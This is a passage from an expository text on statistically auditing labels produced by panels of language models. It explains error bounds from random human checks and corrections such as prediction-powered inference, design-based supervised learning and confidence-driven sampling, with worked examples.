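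| Errors found in 300 labels | Observed error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 300 checks give almost the same limit on the error rate for 10,000 accepted labels as for ten million. The guarantee holds however the models make their mistakes. One in eleven of Kohli's unanimous labels was wrong, and at that error rate a random check of 50 labels would find at least one error 99% of the time.

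An upper limit of 1% on the error rate among 10,000 labels still allows 100 wrong ones, and the audit doesn't locate them. The audit is also weak evidence about rare labels. If 2% of the accepted labels are "fear", a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are right, the error rate among "fear" labels could be as high as 39%. To check this label properly, a builder has to draw a separate random sample of clips labelled "fear", and another of clips without that label to find out how much fear the panel missed. Fang and colleagues similarly advise planning the human-labelled set around any subgroups, such as time periods or data sources, that the researcher intends to analyse separately.

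The limit also does not cover data that arrive later. Next year's clips may come from a different kind of interview, and Fang and colleagues warn that the company behind a hosted model may change it without notice. Either change would require a new audit. A revised prompt would also require one, using newly sampled items. If a builder finds five errors, rewrites the prompt to fix them and checks the same 300 items again, the second result will overstate the prompt's accuracy.

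### Correcting a total

A builder often wants to know how many items have some property, and random checks can then correct the panel's count. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average or a share:

corrected share = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − Yⱼ).

Here f is the panel's label (1 or 0) and Y is the human label. The first sum runs over the N items that only the panel has labelled, and the second runs over the n audited items. The second term is the average amount by which the panel overcounts.

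Suppose a panel marks 30% of 10,000 items as positive. People then label a separate random sample of 500 items from the same source:

| | People: positive | People: negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel: positive** | 100 | 50 |
| **Panel: negative** | 20 | 330 |

The false positives are 10% of the audited items and the false negatives 4%, so the panel overcounts by six points. The corrected share is 30 − 6 = 24%. The 95% interval around it is

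± 1.96 · √(var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N).

The variance of f − Y is 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06² = 0.1364, and the variance of f is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 95% interval is therefore ±1.96 × √(0.1364/500 + 0.21/10,000), or ±3.4 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 24%, but with an interval of ±3.7 points. Treating the panel's 10,000 labels as correct would give a much narrower interval, 30% ± 0.9 points, but the estimate would be wrong.

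The panel's 10,000 labels narrowed the interval only from ±3.7 to ±3.4. About 620 human labels alone would also give ±3.4, so the panel added as much precision as about 120 more human labels. The gain is small because the formula subtracts each of the panel's mistakes at full size, and this panel is wrong on 14% of items.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the problem with a parameter λ, which multiplies the panel's labels in both sums. At λ = 1 the formula is the one above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The software picks the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the narrowest interval, and in this example it picks 0.58. The table shows the result for this panel and two others, with 24% of items truly positive in each case.

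| Panel's false positives and negatives | Human labels alone | Correction with λ = 1 | Correction with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | ±3.7 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |
| 10% and 4% | ±3.7 | ±3.4 | ±2.9 |
| 12% and 10% | ±3.7 | ±4.2 | ±3.4 |

The plain correction applied to the worst of these panels gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. With the best panel, 500 human labels give about the same precision as 1,900 would without a panel.

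Real gains vary just as much. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 449 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, and 189 with the help of an image classifier. To show that a typical gene's activity was above a certain level, they needed 900 labels without a model's predictions and 764 with them. In all their examples, an interval that treated the predictions as correct missed the true value.

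All of this depends on how the builder chooses the audited items. Suppose people had checked 500 items on which the models disagreed, and the panel had 30% false positives and 10% false negatives there. The formula would subtract 20 points and estimate that 10% of items are positive. That estimate would be unreliable, because error rates on split votes are a poor guide to error rates on unanimous ones.

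*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee to estimate how well a model's scores agree with people's using as few human scores as possible. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and has people score the one on which the model's agreement with other models is closest to its value for the whole collection. This lowered the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a single random subset. However, the estimate has no confidence interval with a proven error rate, and the method helps only if agreement between models varies from subset to subset in roughly the same way as agreement with people. That risk seems reasonable when deciding whether a model is worth developing further, but for a published figure I would rather have the random sample's interval, even if it is wider.

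### Correcting a comparison

Most studies use the labels to compare groups or fit a regression, and labelling errors can then make the confidence intervals unreliable. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Maranca, Chung and colleagues, in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, report the same kind of problem with AI labels of images, even when the labelling system is highly accurate.

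Egami and colleagues' remedy is called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with a pseudo-label:

Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) · (Yᵢ − gᵢ),

where gᵢ is a machine prediction of the human label, Rᵢ is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance the item had of a check. As in ACT's loss, each checked item also stands for similar ones that nobody checked. Suppose the panel labels a clip "angry" (1), a person would say "not angry" (0), and 5% of clips get a check. The pseudo-label is 1 if nobody checks the clip and 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 if somebody does. A single pseudo-label is therefore meaningless, but regressions on thousands of them come out right on average.

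The guarantee requires every sampling probability πᵢ to be known and above zero, which a builder can ensure by using a random number generator to choose the items to audit. It places no conditions on the panel. The prediction g can combine several models and prompts, so it can use a panel's vote share. A small program learns g from the audited items, and it predicts each item using only the human labels of other items, so that it isn't tested on labels it learned from.

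For example, the panel that calls older speakers angry too often labels 20% of the older speakers in a large collection as angry, and 10% of the younger ones. People then check 250 random clips from each group.

| | Older speakers | Younger speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's share labelled angry | 20% | 10% |
| Panel says angry, people disagree | 22 of 250 | 5 of 250 |
| People say angry, panel disagrees | 2 of 250 | 5 of 250 |
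| Corrected share | 12% | 10% |

The panel is right on 93% of the audited clips, yet its labels mark older speakers as angry twice as often as younger ones. After correction the gap is two percentage points, with an interval of about ±4.5 points, so the data don't show whether the groups differ. If the two-point gap is real, detecting it would take about five times as many checks.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared the two corrections with estimates from expert labels alone. Both corrections generally did better, and they improved as the total dataset grew. On a set of misinformation articles, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could not find the cause, but they suspect unstable weighting, a known weakness of such estimators.

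### Checking where the model is unsure

An audit can give some items a higher chance of a check than others, as long as each chance is known. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's stated confidence to set the chances. The model labels a text and then gives the probability that its label is right. As human labels come in, a small program uses them to estimate how large the model's errors tend to be at each level of confidence. Texts with larger expected errors get a higher chance of a check, and the weights and λ correct the estimate as before.

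They tested the method, called confidence-driven inference, on GPT-4o's labels for five published questions. The table shows the gain from combining 500 human labels with the model's labels. A gain of 30% means the combination was as good as 650 human labels alone.

| Question | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform checks with λ = 1 | 90% intervals from the model's labels alone that were right |
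|---|---|---|---|
| Does hedging make a request politer? | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Does "we" make a request politer? | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Do words like "proven" go with concern about global warming? | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| What share of articles lean left? | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| What share of articles lean right? | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Overall agreement with human labels does not guarantee that conclusions drawn from a model's labels are correct. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones better on the global warming question than on the other two sets of texts, with a kappa of 0.57, but the relationship estimated from them ran in the opposite direction to the real one.

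It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the confidence scores, because the method in the third column lacks both the targeted checks and the tuning of λ. Tuning alone can help a lot. In the invented example with 10,000 items, it made 500 human labels worth about 840, up from about 620 without it. The two methods are practically equal on the share of articles that lean right.

Tuning λ ensures only that using the model's labels can't make the estimate worse, given the items people checked. But if the confidence scores are misleading, people may check the wrong items, and Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate could then be worse than one from a uniform sample of human labels. They also warn that the results may not hold if the texts change over time.

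### False differences and missed ones

Baumann and colleagues tried both corrections on their 37 tasks. Filling the gaps in the human labels with model labels gave false differences in 30 to 38% of tests. Confidence-driven inference brought this down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrected estimates missed real differences far more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

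The misses happen mostly because an interval that reflects the real uncertainty is wider. Uncorrected labels give an interval that is too narrow, so any gap between two groups looks significant, whether it comes from the texts or from the model. In the example of the angry speakers, the uncorrected labels would show a difference even if there was none.

Baumann and colleagues recommend correction, or human labels alone, for claims of a new discovery. When missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one, as in a replication, they recommend the uncorrected mixture. I find the second recommendation hard to accept, because a method that finds a difference in about a third of the cases where none exists gives weak support to any difference it finds. The estimated sizes can also be wrong. Even when GPT-4o's labels alone correctly showed a difference and its direction, the size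 was off by about 40% on average.

Their finding that 1,000 human labels alone beat both corrections conflicts with the gains Gligorić and colleagues found. The small datasets may explain part of the difference. When people have labelled more than half of a collection, the model can add information only about the rest. The corrections are meant for collections where people have labelled only a tiny share.

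### Probabilities in place of labels

A correction based on human checks works better when the panel's errors are smaller, and one way to reduce those errors is to keep a probability for each item, as in a soft label. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 60% chance that a comment is hateful. If it answers "hateful", it will be off by 1 on 40% of such comments, an average squared error of 0.4. If it answers 0.6, it will be off by 0.4 on 60% of them and by 0.6 on the rest, an average squared error of 0.24.

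*Beyond Hard Labels* compared probabilities with hard labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on sentences from news articles, online comments and reports of protests. Without human checks, probabilities gave lower errors in only five of nine comparisons. With the prediction-powered correction, they gave lower errors in all nine, by 3% to 21%. With design-based supervised learning, they also gave lower errors in all nine, but by at most 4%, probably because that method already uses the human labels to learn how reliable each answer is.

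In the same results, a plain correction of hard labels with λ = 1 gave larger errors than the human labels alone for the comments and the protest reports, with all three models. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities had smaller errors than the human labels alone in every case. A panel's vote shares could replace the probabilities, although the study used single models.

### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

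People often check the results as the human labels come in and stop when the results seem clear, which makes an ordinary confidence interval less reliable than its stated level. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if they check once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If they check ten times, after equal batches of labels, and stop as soon as the interval excludes a particular value, they will exclude that value about 19% of the time when it is the true one.

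*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds intervals that stay valid however often one looks at the results during checking. For each possible value of the true share, an imaginary gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. The gambler betting against the correct value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. At any moment, the interval contains the values whose gamblers have not yet reached that amount. As in confidence-driven inference, people are more likely to check items on which their answers are hard to predict, and every item has some minimum chance of being checked.

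One test used Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best earlier method needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 random human labels if the builder fixes the number in advance, so the method used more than twice as many in exchange for the freedom to stop at any time. That freedom makes sense for a stream of data that somebody monitors for months, but a finished dataset needs fewer labels if the builder chooses the sample size first and calculates the interval once.

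### When the checkers are wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the audit labels are correct. Suppose a panel is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no labels, the human checkers are wrong on 3%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In an audit of 300 labels, the panel and the checkers will disagree on about 12, and about nine of those disagreements will be the checkers' mistakes. The panel's error rate will appear to be about 4% instead of 1%. If the checkers and the panel tend to make the same mistakes, the audit will count those labels as correct, which can make the panel look better than it is.

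The usual response is to have two people label each audited item and an expert settle the disagreements. This misses errors on which both people agree, just as a panel's unanimous votes can hide shared errors. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, require the expert to also review some of the items on which the two people agree, chosen at random with a known probability.

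Say two people label 5,000 clips and agree on 4,500. The expert sees a random 450 of those and overturns nine. Each stands for ten, so about 90 of the agreed labels are wrong, and an expert who had seen only the disagreements would have found none of them. Chew and Williams apply the pseudo-label formula twice, once to correct the ordinary human labels with the expert's, and again to correct the machine's labels with the result:

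M̂ᵢ = μᵢ + (Vᵢ/ρᵢ) · (Aᵢ − μᵢ),  Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) · (M̂ᵢ − gᵢ).

For item i, Aᵢ is the expert's label, Vᵢ is 1 if the expert saw the item, ρᵢ is the probability that the expert saw it, and μᵢ is a prediction of the expert's label from the two people's answers and the machine's.

In simulations and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, this lowered the error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. It helps only if the ordinary labels contain some information about the expert's. Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever label the expert procedure would give, which is reasonable for a question such as whether a comment breaks a site's rules, but an expert judging what a speaker felt is still only an outside observer.
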